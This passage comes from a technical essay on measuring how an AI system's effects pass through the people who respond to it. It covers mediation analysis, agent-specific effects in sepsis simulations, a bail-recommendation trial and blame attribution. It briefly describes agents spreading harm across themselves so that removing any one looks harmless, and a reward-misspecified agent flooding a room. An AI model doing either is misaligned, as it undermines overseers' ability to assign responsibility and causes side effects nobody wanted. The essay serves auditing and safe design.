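A simpler example shows how much information can be missing. A delivery robot can take either of two routes through a yard. Each day it blocks one of a building's two entrances, and whichever route it takes, it blocks each entrance half the time. Call the clear entrance $S$. A courier arrives, sees which entrance is clear and goes to it, so the courier's choice $H$ always equals $S$. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the courier gets in, which requires $H$ and $S$ to match. The courier always gets in, so changing the route has a total effect of 0 on $Y$.

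For the effect through the courier alone, the courier has to react as if the robot had taken the new route, while the entrance that is really clear is the one the reference route would have left clear. The courier now gets in only on days when both routes would have left the same entrance clear. If the routes would have differed on a share $q$ of days, the effect is

$$P(S_a = S_{a^*}) - 1 = -q$$

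Two models of the robot show why we can't learn $q$ from experiments:

| | The route makes no difference to which entrance is clear | Changing the route always swaps the entrances |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the north entrance is clear, on either route | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the courier gets in, on either route | 100% | 100% |
| Share of days on which the routes would have differed ($q$) | 0% | 100% |
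| Effect of the route through the courier alone | 0 | −1 |

Both models would predict the same results if an experimenter assigned routes at random, blocked entrances by hand or sent the courier to either entrance, in any combination. If changing the route swaps the entrances only on some days, the effect can be any number between −1 and 0. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models. The action changes the witness in every case in one model and in a third of cases in the other, yet every experiment has the same results in both.

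This structure is common wherever people respond to changes an AI has made to the world, and not just to its announcements. A driver responds to traffic that a routing system has shifted, and a programmer responds to code that an assistant has rewritten. The traffic and the code also affect the outcome directly, so they are recanting witnesses.

Hidden common causes can produce the same conflict. If frailty affects both monitoring and recovery but wasn't recorded, the two belong to what Steen and Vansteelandt call a district, a group of variables linked by hidden causes. To find the direct effect, we would need monitoring under one action and recovery under the other, but we can't average over frailty separately for each. So the rule for graphs with hidden variables replaces the recanting witness with a recanting district.

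With stronger assumptions about the equations, the data can determine the effect. In a linear model without interactions, the action changes the witness by the same amount in every case, so the witness's value in one world determines its value in the other. Andrews and Didelez describe a weaker condition, rank preservation, under which the cases that rank highest under one action also rank highest under the other. (Noise monotonicity, which researchers use for longer chains of decisions, works in a similar way.) For the robot, rank preservation would mean that $S$ never changes and the effect is 0. But the experiments give no reason to prefer that assumption to a model in which the entrances always swap.

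### Simulators and random draws

In a simulator, the noise is available, so an analyst can find $q$ by simulating a day with one route, saving the random numbers, and reusing them to simulate the same day with the other route. Designers can compute path-specific objectives for training agents this way, even when there is a recanting witness.

The answer then depends on details of the simulator's program that no real data can check. Suppose a programmer wants each entrance to be clear half the time. The program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and clear the north entrance whenever the number is below 0.5, whatever the route. Or it might reverse that rule for one of the routes. Both programs produce the right frequencies, but the effect through the courier is 0 in the first and −1 in the second. A simulator therefore needs realistic averages and a realistic account of what causes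 the variation around them. That account is hardest to get for people's behaviour.

Other researchers change the question so that ordinary data can answer it. Interventional effects, also known as randomised effects, replace the response a particular person would have had with a random draw from the responses of everyone under the same action. If $G_a$ is such a draw under action $a$, the interventional indirect effect is

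$$E[Y_{a^*,G_a}] - E[Y_{a^*,G_{a^*}}]$$

Estimating this effect does not require cross-world independence, because the draw is independent of the patient by construction. In the sepsis example the effect is 0.10, the same as the natural indirect effect calculated earlier. If clinicians chose whom to monitor by looking for fragile patients, the natural indirect effect would change, but this effect would stay at 0.10 because the random draw removes their judgement from the calculation.

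The loss is large in the courier example. A randomly drawn courier goes to each entrance half the time, and so gets in half the time, whatever route the draw comes from. The interventional effect is therefore 0 for every value of $q$, and the average outcome in both terms is 0.5, although the real courier always gets in. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, also doubt that such effects correspond to a realistic policy, since doctors will rarely use random regimes of this kind.

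A more recent variant uses the random draw only where the recanting witness would need two values. The draw, or "recanting twin", replaces the witness on one of the two paths, and the witness keeps its own value on the other. If a path has no effect on anyone, its recanting-twin effect is correctly zero. Le and colleagues tested how well these effects match the natural path-specific effects they replace when a path can help some people and harm others. In 320 simulated settings across four scenarios, the two had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's two counterfactual values, which is the same kind of unobservable quantity as $q$. Le and colleagues also show how to calculate limits on the gap between the two effects from data when the outcome is yes-or-no. A small upper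 limit would justify using the recanting-twin effect as an approximation, and ranking paths by these effects without calculating that limit seems unwise.

### Splitting the action

Robins and Richardson proposed another approach, which is to ask whether we could replace the action with two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it only by other routes. The resulting separable effects compare combinations of these components, so an experiment could make each comparison in a single world.

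An AI adviser suits this approach well, because what the system executes and what it shows people are often separate pieces of software. Let $A_Y$ be the treatment that the system's pump delivers and $A_H$ the recommendation on the clinician's screen. Normally they match. An experiment can randomise them separately, which creates the mismatches between pump and chart that we imagined earlier, and measure the four recovery rates that we had to calculate by assuming independence. If clinicians were good at choosing whom to monitor, the experiment might show a recovery rate of 0.65 instead of 0.58 when the pump delivers the vasopressor and the screen recommends fluids. The experimenters would not need to record the monitoring, because changing only the screen captures the effect of everything clinicians do in response to it, including things nobody thought to measure.

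The experiment works only if the treatment in the pump does not influence how the clinician monitors the patient. In an intensive care unit it probably would, because the vasopressor raises the patient's blood pressure and the clinician can see the reading. Experimenters can partly test for this by comparing clinicians who saw the same screen while the pump delivered different treatments. If their monitoring differs, the treatment is influencing them. Blood pressure would then be a recanting witness, because it affects both the clinician and the patient's recovery, and splitting the recommendation would not remove the problem.

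Avin and colleagues' result explains the limitation. They show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action. Splitting the action handles these arrows because each can have its own component. But the courier's arrow leaves $S$, not the robot's route. To split $S$, the experimenter would have to show the courier the entrance that the other route would have left clear that day, and nobody knows which entrance that is.

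The ethical objection to deceiving clinicians about real patients also remains, so a hospital would have to run this experiment on mannequins or in software. Some AI actions have no separate components. When a chatbot tries to persuade someone, the message is both what the system does and what the person sees. Nabi and Benkeser add that a separable effect is only as interesting as the modified action it describes. If nobody would build a system whose screen shows something different from what its pump does, the result is mainly useful for explaining how the ordinary system works.

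### Markers and proxies

Nabi and Benkeser's own proposal is to look for a variable that exists before the action and fixes how the mediator would respond. They call it a susceptibility marker. Their examples include a vaccine trial in which researchers want to know how much of the vaccine's effect on heart inflammation comes from preventing infection. The marker would indicate whether a person's exposure and biology were such that they would catch the disease if unvaccinated. With a marker $B$ that always equals $M(0)$, the mediator's value without the treatment, the cross-world average becomes an ordinary mixture:

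$$E[Y(1, M(0))] = \sum_b P(B=b)\; E[Y(1,b) \mid B=b]$$

Every term now concerns one world. This requires two strong conditions. People without the marker must never have the mediator, treated or not, and people with the marker must always have the mediator in the arm the analyst wants to reconstruct. Together, these conditions imply that the treatment can only prevent the mediator or only cause it. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that this is usually plausible.

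In the sepsis example, the marker might be a ward rule that every patient on a vasopressor gets extra monitoring. If wards without the rule never ordered the monitoring, the presence of the rule would equal $H_1$, the response to a vasopressor recommendation. This would help us work out $Y_{0,H_1}$, and so the natural indirect effect of 0.10, but it would not give us $H_0$, which we need for the natural direct effect. A recorded marker has an advantage over cross-world independence because a trial can refute it, in this case by finding a single monitored patient on a ward without the rule.

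Two other recent papers use proxies for variables that nobody can measure. Suppose an AI's recommendation changes how worried a clinician is, and the worry affects both the monitoring and the rest of the patient's care. Worry is then a hidden recanting witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how two imperfect measurements, such as a questionnaire and the number of times the clinician opens the patient's chart, can stand in for it. The analyst looks for a function of one measurement whose average matches the average outcome at every value of the other. Under the method's conditions, the two averages also match at every level of worry, so the analyst can use the function in place of worry.

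The method works only under demanding conditions. Given the clinician's worry, the questionnaire must contain no further information about monitoring or recovery, and the chart count must be unrelated to the recommendation, the questionnaire and the monitoring. Both measurements must also be rich enough to reflect all the variation in worry, so if worry has five levels, each measurement needs at least five. The method still assumes cross-world independence. It estimates only the effect along the path that bypasses the witness, from the recommendation straight to monitoring and then to recovery. The effects along paths that run through the witness and split there still cannot be identified.

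That limited target can still be useful. In *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider whether good prenatal care reduces preterm births by preventing preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Earlier analyses had found that care increased preterm births through preeclampsia, possibly because care leads some women to quit smoking and withdrawal makes preeclampsia worse. The natural indirect effect combines this path through smoking with the path doctors are interested in, and can have the opposite sign from the effect along the doctors' path alone. Bai and colleagues use proxies to isolate the path that bypasses smoking, while allowing for hidden causes, such as exposure to violence, that affect every variable in the graph. Their method also assumes cross-world independence among women with the same hidden causes.

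### When the AI can act only through a person

The problem is much easier if the AI cannot affect the outcome directly. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied such a case in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the person, including their age, current charge and criminal history, to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

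The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. Arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen it, so showing it could influence their later behaviour only by changing the judge's decision. The causal graph therefore has no direct arrow from the recommendation to behaviour, and comparing the two groups estimates the effect through the judge without any cross-world assumption. The design would fail if a judge told someone their score and this changed how they behaved. It could also fail if seeing recommendations in some cases changed how the judge decided others, so the researchers analysed only first arrests to make this less likely.

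The interim data cover 1,891 cases:

| | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, system recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, system recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |

Showing the judge the system's recommendation raised agreement between the two by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9% to 75.5%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The share of people who got cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. The judge followed the system more often both when it recommended cash bail and when it didn't, and the changes nearly cancelled out.

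Judging whether this made the decisions better also depends on outcomes nobody observed. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have offended after release on a signature bond. The researchers therefore can't calculate how often the judge imposed bail unnecessarily, with or without the recommendation, but they can calculate the difference between the two rates. Because of the randomisation, both groups contain about the same proportion of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If a larger share of those people get signature bonds in one group, the share who get unnecessary bail is smaller by the same amount. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct, and their estimates were fairly precise. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI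 in judicial decisions, likewise concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The trial had no group in which the system decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how it would have performed. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the system alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, and that its error rate for new violent crime would have been significantly higher. An evaluator who looked only at the system's recommendations would have thought it harmful, but the judge overruled enough of them to prevent most of the harm.

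The reference action in this trial is silence, so the results describe the effect of showing a recommendation, not the effect of recommending bail instead of release. To measure the second effect, the researchers would have had to randomise the content of the recommendation. The trial also can't identify the cases in which the recommendation changed the judge's decision, because the judge decided each case either with the recommendation or without it. Based on the counts in the table, and ignoring sampling error, the recommendation could have changed the decision in anywhere from 5% to 51% of cases.

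## Following an effect through people over many steps

The bail trial and the sepsis examples so far stop after one recommendation and one response. Real treatment goes on for days, and each new recommendation is for a patient whose condition depends partly on what the clinician did after the last one. An early recommendation can affect the outcome through the patient's condition, the clinician's later decisions and the AI's later recommendations, and these also affect one another.

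### A clinician reacting to the wrong world

Suppose an AI recommended treatment C in two rounds, the clinician didn't override it in either, and the patient died. Triantafyllou and colleagues ask how much of the effect of recommending treatment E in the first round would have passed through the clinician. One possible answer, based on Pearl's procedure, is to show the clinician E in the first round but give the patient C unless the clinician overrides the recommendation. We also hold the AI's second recommendation at C so that none of the effect passes through the AI.

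This works in the first round. In the second round, the clinician reacts to a patient who never received E and to an AI that acted as if it had never recommended E. If the AI had recommended E, the clinician would have faced a patient in a different state and perhaps a different second recommendation.

An invented patient shows how much this can matter. She dies if she receives C twice, but survives if she receives E and then C. She also survives if the clinician steps in with another treatment, V, in the second round, whatever she received in the first. As a side effect, E makes her blood pressure drop sharply for a few hours. The AI would have recommended C in the second round in any case.

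Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over with V whenever a patient's blood pressure drops sharply. The path-specific effect is then 0, because this clinician doesn't react to seeing E on the screen and we have stopped E from reaching the patient, so the second round goes as it did in reality. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that the measure is always 0 for a clinician like this. Yet if the AI had recommended E, the patient's blood pressure would have dropped and the clinician would have taken over.

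We could try to fix the measure by letting E reach the patient while still holding the AI's second recommendation at C. The effect is then 1 for the clinician who watches blood pressure, but it is also 1 for a clinician who never overrides anything. In the second case E saves the patient, so it is wrong to attribute the effect to the clinician.

### Three worlds

The agent-specific effect avoids both problems. It is the part of an action's effect that passes through the later actions of a chosen set of agents, here just the clinician. Calculating it takes three runs of the model with the same noise:

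1. In the alternative world, the AI recommends E and everyone responds as they normally would. We write down what the clinician does in each round.
2. In the reference world, the AI recommends C. For a case that has already happened, this is what actually took place. We write down the AI's later recommendations.
3. In the mixed world, the AI recommends C and makes its later recommendations from the reference world, while the clinician takes the actions we wrote down in the alternative world. The patient responds to this combination.

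The effect is the outcome in the mixed world minus the outcome in the reference world. For an action $a$, a reference action $a^*$ and a chosen set of agents $N$, it is on average

$$ASE^{N} = E\big[Y_{a^*,\,N_a,\,R_{a^*}}\big] - E\big[Y_{a^*}\big]$$

where $N_a$ stands for the later actions that the chosen agents would take under $a$, and $R_{a^*}$ for the later actions that the remaining agents would take under $a^*$. With a single round and a single clinician, this is the natural indirect effect. Over several rounds, no choice of arrows in Pearl's procedure can reproduce it, because that procedure compares only two worlds.

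For the invented patient, the measures come out as follows:

| | Clinician watches only the patient | Clinician never overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of recommending E | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific effect, E kept from the patient | 0 | 0 |
| Path-specific effect, E allowed to reach the patient | 1 | 1 |
| Agent-specific effect through the clinician | 1 | 0 |

Only the agent-specific effect distinguishes the two clinicians. It relies on a mixed world in which the clinician takes over with V even though the patient's blood pressure never dropped. No real clinician would do that, so a hospital couldn't arrange this world, but it can still be used to work out how much of the effect to attribute to each path.

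The 1 in the bottom row also does not show that E was no better than C. This patient would have survived on E followed by C without any help from the clinician. Either the treatment or the clinician's reaction to it was enough to save her, so an effect of 1 through the clinician leaves open how good the AI's recommendation was.

### Noise monotonicity

The patient's condition between rounds is a recanting witness, so data alone cannot determine the agent-specific effect when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Triantafyllou and colleagues add an assumption they call noise monotonicity. We order each variable's possible values and assume that, with the variable's direct causes held fixed, a larger noise term never produces a value earlier in that order.

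We can represent the earlier monitoring rates, 20% after a fluids recommendation and 70% after a vasopressor recommendation, with a noise term $U$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The clinician orders monitoring after a fluids recommendation if $U$ is above 0.8, and after a vasopressor recommendation if $U$ is above 0.3. So any clinician who would order monitoring after a fluids recommendation would also order it after a vasopressor recommendation.

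The same construction works for any variable with a finite number of values. We draw $U$, go through the values in order, and stop at the first one whose cumulative probability reaches $U$. The assumption therefore puts no restriction on the frequencies we can observe. What it restricts is how a person's behaviour in one situation relates to the same person's behaviour in another. For two settings $c$ and $c'$ of a variable's causes, it implies

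$$P(X_c = x,\ X_{c'} = x') = \max\big(0,\ \min[F_c(x), F_{c'}(x')] - \max[F^-_c(x), F^-_{c'}(x')]\big)$$

where $F_c(x)$ is the probability of a value at or before $x$ in the order, and $F^-_c(x)$ the probability of a value strictly before it. We can estimate everything on the right from ordinary records. The left-hand side is the cross-world probability that no experiment can measure. Together with independent noise terms, this is enough to identify agent-specific effects for a case that has already happened, and many other counterfactuals too.

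Relying on an assumption here is a serious drawback, because very different assumptions fit the same records. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) treats an agent's random choices in different situations as independent. On that assumption, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of clinicians would order monitoring after a fluids recommendation but not after a vasopressor recommendation. Under noise monotonicity, none would.

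With three or more values, the answer also depends on how the values are ordered. Suppose that after one recommendation half of all clinicians give antibiotics and half give a vasopressor, while after another half give a vasopressor and half use mechanical ventilation. If a clinician saw the first recommendation and gave the vasopressor, our answer about what the same clinician would have done after seeing the second depends on the order of the three treatments.

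- If the order is antibiotics, vasopressor, ventilation, this clinician has a high $U$ and would have used ventilation.
- If the order is vasopressor, antibiotics, ventilation, this clinician has a low $U$ and would have given the vasopressor again.

Treatments have no natural order, unlike blood pressure readings. Eight treatments can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and a hospital's records provide no basis for choosing one.

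Other assumptions have the same weakness. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), most researchers who calculate counterfactuals for sequences of decisions adopt one causal model to get a single answer. The alternative is to calculate bounds that allow for every model compatible with the data, but these are often very wide, sometimes running from 0 to 1. That paper adds milder assumptions to narrow the bounds. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the transition probabilities, which real hospital data would certainly involve. For a finding about one patient's death, reporting a range seems more honest than reporting a number that depends on how somebody ordered the treatments.

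### Replaying a case

Once an analyst has a model and has chosen the orders, estimating an agent-specific effect is a matter of simulation:

1. Infer the noise. Draw a full set of noise terms from those that could have produced what actually happened. If a clinician ordered monitoring after a fluids recommendation, for example, the draw for that clinician must lie above 0.8.
2. Replay the case with the alternative action and the same noise, and let everyone respond.
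3. Replay it again with the original action. Hold the other agents to what they actually did, and swap in the chosen agents' actions from the previous replay.
4. Record whether the outcome of interest occurs.
5. Repeat with new draws of the noise, average the results, and subtract the actual outcome.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the model reproduces the observed probabilities and noise monotonicity holds for the chosen orders. They used 100 draws for each effect in their experiments.

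Their first test environment, Graph, has a known causal model, so they could compare their estimates with the true effects. Six agents move from a starting point through three layers of three nodes each to three final nodes, and succeed if two of them end up at each final node. At each intermediate node, the most reliable agent moves at random 5% of the time and the least reliable 30%. From 500 failed runs, the researchers selected all 854 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. They estimated the effect of each action through each of the 31 possible groups of the other agents.

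The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rates of random movement were wrong by up to 0.05, especially where the true effect was small. Assuming the wrong order of the moves (up, down and straight) could produce large errors. Reversing the correct order did little harm, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call interesting, but this follows from the formula above, which gives the same probabilities when we reverse the order of the values. The small errors probably came from using only 100 draws. An analyst therefore can't infer from this result that other wrong orders would also do little harm.

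### What the sepsis simulations found

The second environment simulates sepsis treatment. Each patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and a 20% chance of having diabetes. In each of up to 20 rounds, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation, and a simulated clinician accepts it or substitutes another. To give the clinician good reason to disagree, the researchers trained the clinician's policy on the simulator's true probabilities and the AI's policy on a version that overstated how well antibiotics work and understated how well vasopressors work. A trust parameter controls how often the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation.

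For each level of trust, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 runs in which treatment failed. They looked for single actions, by either the AI or the clinician, where a different choice would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, and found 9,197 of them. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of these AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. In those cases, changing the AI's recommendation would usually have saved the patient even if it had worked only by changing what the clinician did. An investigator who looked only at the total effect would have missed this and concluded that the AI made a fatal mistake.

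The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every recommendation, but the path-specific effect stayed above 0. When the clinician overrode every recommendation, the path-specific effect of the clinician's actions through the AI was still nonzero, even though the AI did not influence the treatment.

This is good evidence that the two measures differ in practice, but weaker evidence that agent-specific effects can show how much real clinicians trust an AI, as Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest they could. An effect of 0 at full trust follows from the definition, since a clinician who never acts has no actions to swap in. The simulated clinician's tendency to override the AI also doesn't depend on the patient. And the 40% comes from failed treatments in which one different action would very probably have prevented the failure, so it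 is weak evidence about the AI's recommendations in general.

The researchers did not know the simulator's underlying causal model, so they had to choose the orders themselves. They repeated the analysis with five other randomly selected sets of orders and found similar trends. This supports the averages, but it doesn't show that the estimate for any particular patient would stay the same. An inquiry into a patient's death needs the estimate for that patient.

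### Dividing up the whole effect

An investigator may also want to know where the rest of the effect went. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the total effect of an action into a part that passes through everyone's later actions and a part that passes through changes in the environment, such as the patient's condition. If $N$ now includes every agent, the division is

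$$E[Y_a] - E[Y_{a^*}] = \big(E[Y_{a^*,N_a}] - E[Y_{a^*}]\big) - \big(E[Y_{a^*,N_a}] - E[Y_a]\big)$$

The first bracket is the agent-specific effect through all agents together. The second is the reverse state-specific effect. To find it, we start in the world with the alternative action, restore the original action while leaving everyone's later actions as they are, and measure how much the outcome changes. The equation always holds because the same quantity appears in both brackets and cancels.

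In one worked example, a simulated patient's treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician had followed the AI's recommendation of ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. If the patient had received ventilation at step 10 but the AI and the clinician had then acted as they would have after vasopressors, the estimated probability would have been 0.374. This is the effect through agents, and it makes up 45.6% of the total effect. It includes the AI's later recommendations as well as the clinician's own later decisions, because the action being changed is the clinician's. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, passes through the patient's condition.

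Like the natural direct and indirect effects, these shares depend on the order of the changes. Here, the change to the agents' actions comes first and the change to the patient's condition second.

Dividing the effect among the agents raises a similar problem, because the separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. In 8,728 high-effect actions from 600 failed treatments in the sepsis simulator, the researchers found that the separate effects through the clinician and the AI together differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. For example, each separate effect is 0 if a patient survives only when both the clinician and the AI change what they do later, but each equals the whole joint effect if either change alone would be enough.

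*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* deals with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group achieves together. We add the agents one at a time, note how much each one changes the result, and average over all the orders in which we could have added them. With two agents, the clinician's share is

$$\phi_{clinician} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,ASE^{clinician} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(ASE^{both} - ASE^{AI}\big)$$

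The shares always add up to the joint effect, and no other rule satisfies the four fairness conditions the researchers impose. One of these is that agents who contribute equally get equal shares. It is a little odd that the method treats the agents symmetrically but uses a single order for the agents and the environment. The exact calculation also becomes impractical with many agents, because the number of groups doubles with each added agent.

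*HANSARD* (2026), a proposal for recording and replaying the runs of AI agents, does not divide the shared part. Its replays remove one agent's contribution and rerun all the other agents, letting them compensate. When several agents can do the same harmful thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless by itself. *HANSARD* therefore compares the harm prevented by removing all the agents together with the harm prevented by removing them one at a time. A large gap is a warning that the harm was spread across agents, possibly on purpose.

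### An adviser that gets no credit

The follow-up paper also tests the decomposition on a small grid world, and the results are relevant to any AI that only gives advice. Two actors trained by reinforcement learning fetch coloured objects and deliver them to matching locations. A planner built on a pretrained Llama language model tells them what to pick up and where to take it. Pink objects are worth more than green ones, but their delivery route carries larger random penalties.

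In the original run, the planner told both actors to fetch pink objects. The researchers then made the second actor disobey and pick up a green one. The planner detected this and sent that actor to the green location instead. In the replay they show, the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0, because the actor avoided more in penalties than it lost by delivering a less valuable object.

The decomposition assigns all of the effect that passes through agents to the second actor, and none to the first actor or the planner. The first actor's zero is easy to accept, since it behaved the same way in both runs. The planner's zero is harder to accept, since the second actor went to the green location because the planner told it to. But the planner can't move anything itself. Its instructions affect the outcome only through the actors' movements, so changing the instructions while holding those movements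 fixed has no effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers instead changed the planner's instruction to tell the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same, but this time all of it passed through the second actor's response rather than directly through the environment.

So under this method, credit goes to whoever carries out a decision, even when someone else's advice caused it. This problem doesn't arise for the AI in the sepsis simulator, because the patient receives the treatment the AI recommends unless the clinician steps in. But an AI that only advises a clinician, who then writes every order, would score 0 for all its later recommendations, however closely the clinician followed them. That is a serious drawback if the aim is to find out how an AI influences people.

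### From effects to blame

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* suggests using the results to assign blame. In the worked example, the clinician could perhaps be expected to foresee how vasopressors would affect the patient, but not how the AI would change its later recommendations, especially if they had never worked with that version of the AI. The researchers propose subtracting the AI's share of the effect from the clinician's blame. This leaves the clinician with 73.5%, made up of the 54.4% that passes through the patient's condition and about 19% that passes through the clinician's own later decisions.

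It is reasonable to blame people less for what they couldn't foresee, but the number is misleadingly precise. It depends on noise monotonicity, the order of the treatments, changing the agents before the environment, and the Shapley value. It also assumes that the clinician could foresee everything about the patient and nothing about the AI. But clinicians who had used the system for a year would know quite a lot about how it reacts, and septic patients are not very predictable.

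A comparison in *AUDITA* (2026) shows how much a measure of effect can differ from a measure of responsibility. It tested several methods on real failures in a pipeline of AI agents solving school maths problems. Shapley values had an average error of 0.223, compared with 0.408 for methods that score one step at a time and 0.589 for a language model that read the whole record and assigned responsibility. *AUDITA*'s own method, which checks whether each agent violated a duty and can consult the correct answer to the problem, had an error of 0.170. But *AUDITA* measured these errors against a standard that treats an agent as blameless if it violated no duty, even if its answer was wrong, so the ranking is less informative if we don't accept that standard.

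### When people respond to the system itself

All these calculations assume that each agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, stays the same. The clinician may react differently to E than to C, but follows the same rule for reacting to recommendations in the alternative, reference and mixed worlds. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave policy changes to future work.

The assumption is reasonable for one changed recommendation, which is unlikely to alter how a clinician views the AI in general. It is less plausible for a long series, since a clinician who sees the AI make three mistakes in a night will probably start checking everything. Analysts could handle this by including the clinician's experience with the AI in the model's description of the current situation, but they would still have to assume a fixed rule for how that experience changes trust.

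People also respond to what kind of system they think they are dealing with. Suppose clinicians order extra monitoring after a vasopressor recommendation because they take it as a sign that the patient is very ill. The hospital then replaces the AI with one that recommends vasopressors for everybody, and tells the clinicians, who can no longer infer anything about a patient from the recommendation. If they go back to monitoring 20% of patients, average recovery will be 0.58 instead of 0.78, and the gain over recommending fluids for everybody will be 0.14 instead of 0.34.

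Hammond and colleagues represent this with mechanised causal games. A causal game is a causal graph in which some variables are decisions and others measure how well each agent does. The mechanised version adds a node for each agent's policy, with an arrow to the decisions it governs, and a node for the probability distribution of each other variable. Arrows into a policy node show what the agent takes into account when choosing that policy. In the hospital, one arrow runs from the AI's recommendation to the clinician's decision, and another from the AI's policy to the clinician's policy. The agent-specific effect includes only the first of these routes.

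The graph lets us distinguish two kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention happens after everyone has chosen a policy, so nobody can adapt their policy to it. A pre-policy intervention happens before then, and those affected know about it when they choose their policies.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and who gets a payoff of 5 from being hired. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The only information the firm's automated hiring system has is whether the worker went to university. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. In one stable arrangement, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires every applicant without a degree but would reject a graduate, so the worker's payoff is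 5.

A lottery now sends half of all workers to university. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it rejects the graduates, who average −1.5, while the others still get 5, so the overall average is 1.75. If the firm does know, it realises that a degree doesn't indicate how hard someone works, and its best policy is to hire everyone, which raises the average to 4.25. The lottery and the workers are the same in both cases, so the difference of 2.5 comes entirely from the firm's change of policy.

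A change of policy can also turn a benefit into a harm. Hammond and colleagues modelled a proposal by the UK's financial regulator to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. The regulator expected renewing customers to pay less and customers to be better off on average. In the model, two firms with pricing algorithms had been charging new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. After the ban, one firm did better by charging everyone £288 and the other by charging everyone £250, because 28% of customers never switch and the rest find switching costly. The average benefit to customers fell from £52 to about £23. Removing the cost of switching at the same time reversed the result, with both firms charging £224 and customers gaining £20. The model is very simple, with only two firms and a single round of pricing, but a calculation that held the firms' pricing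 rules fixed would not have shown the harm to customers.

Often only some people know about a change. A hospital might tell its clinicians, but not its patients, about an update to the AI. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to this case, so that each agent adapts only to the interventions it can see.

An agent can also be responsible for harm that results from how others adapt their policies to its own. Hammond and colleagues suggest that if one agent's change of policy leaves another with only one rational response, and that response causes harm, the first agent is at least partly to blame. They add that assigning blame is more complicated when each agent's policy depends on the other's, as it does when developers retrain an AI on the decisions of the clinicians who use it.

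Calculating these effects requires a theory of how people choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues mostly assume that everyone responds optimally to everyone else, though their framework also allows for people who settle for something good enough. Even if everyone is perfectly rational, several stable arrangements may be possible, as in the hiring example, and the calculation then gives a set of values. A hospital would do better to observe how its clinicians adapt when it changes the system. It can't learn this from records collected under a single version of the AI if the clinicians were responding to the same policy throughout.

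## Side-effect penalties and other people's choices

An investigator works out effects after something has gone wrong. A designer can use them earlier, to train an agent that does its task and otherwise changes little. Without some such restraint, an agent told to keep a cauldron full of water would do slightly better by flooding the whole room, because a flooded room makes it even less likely that the cauldron ends up empty. Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't disturb, so designers subtract a general charge for change, an impact penalty, from the task reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

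$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

$s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state we compare it with. $d$ measures the distance between the two, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable $\beta$, a robot crossing a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps, but a robot told to make an omelette will still break the eggs. The obvious baseline is the world in which the agent did nothing, which makes inaction the reference action.

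### Clinginess

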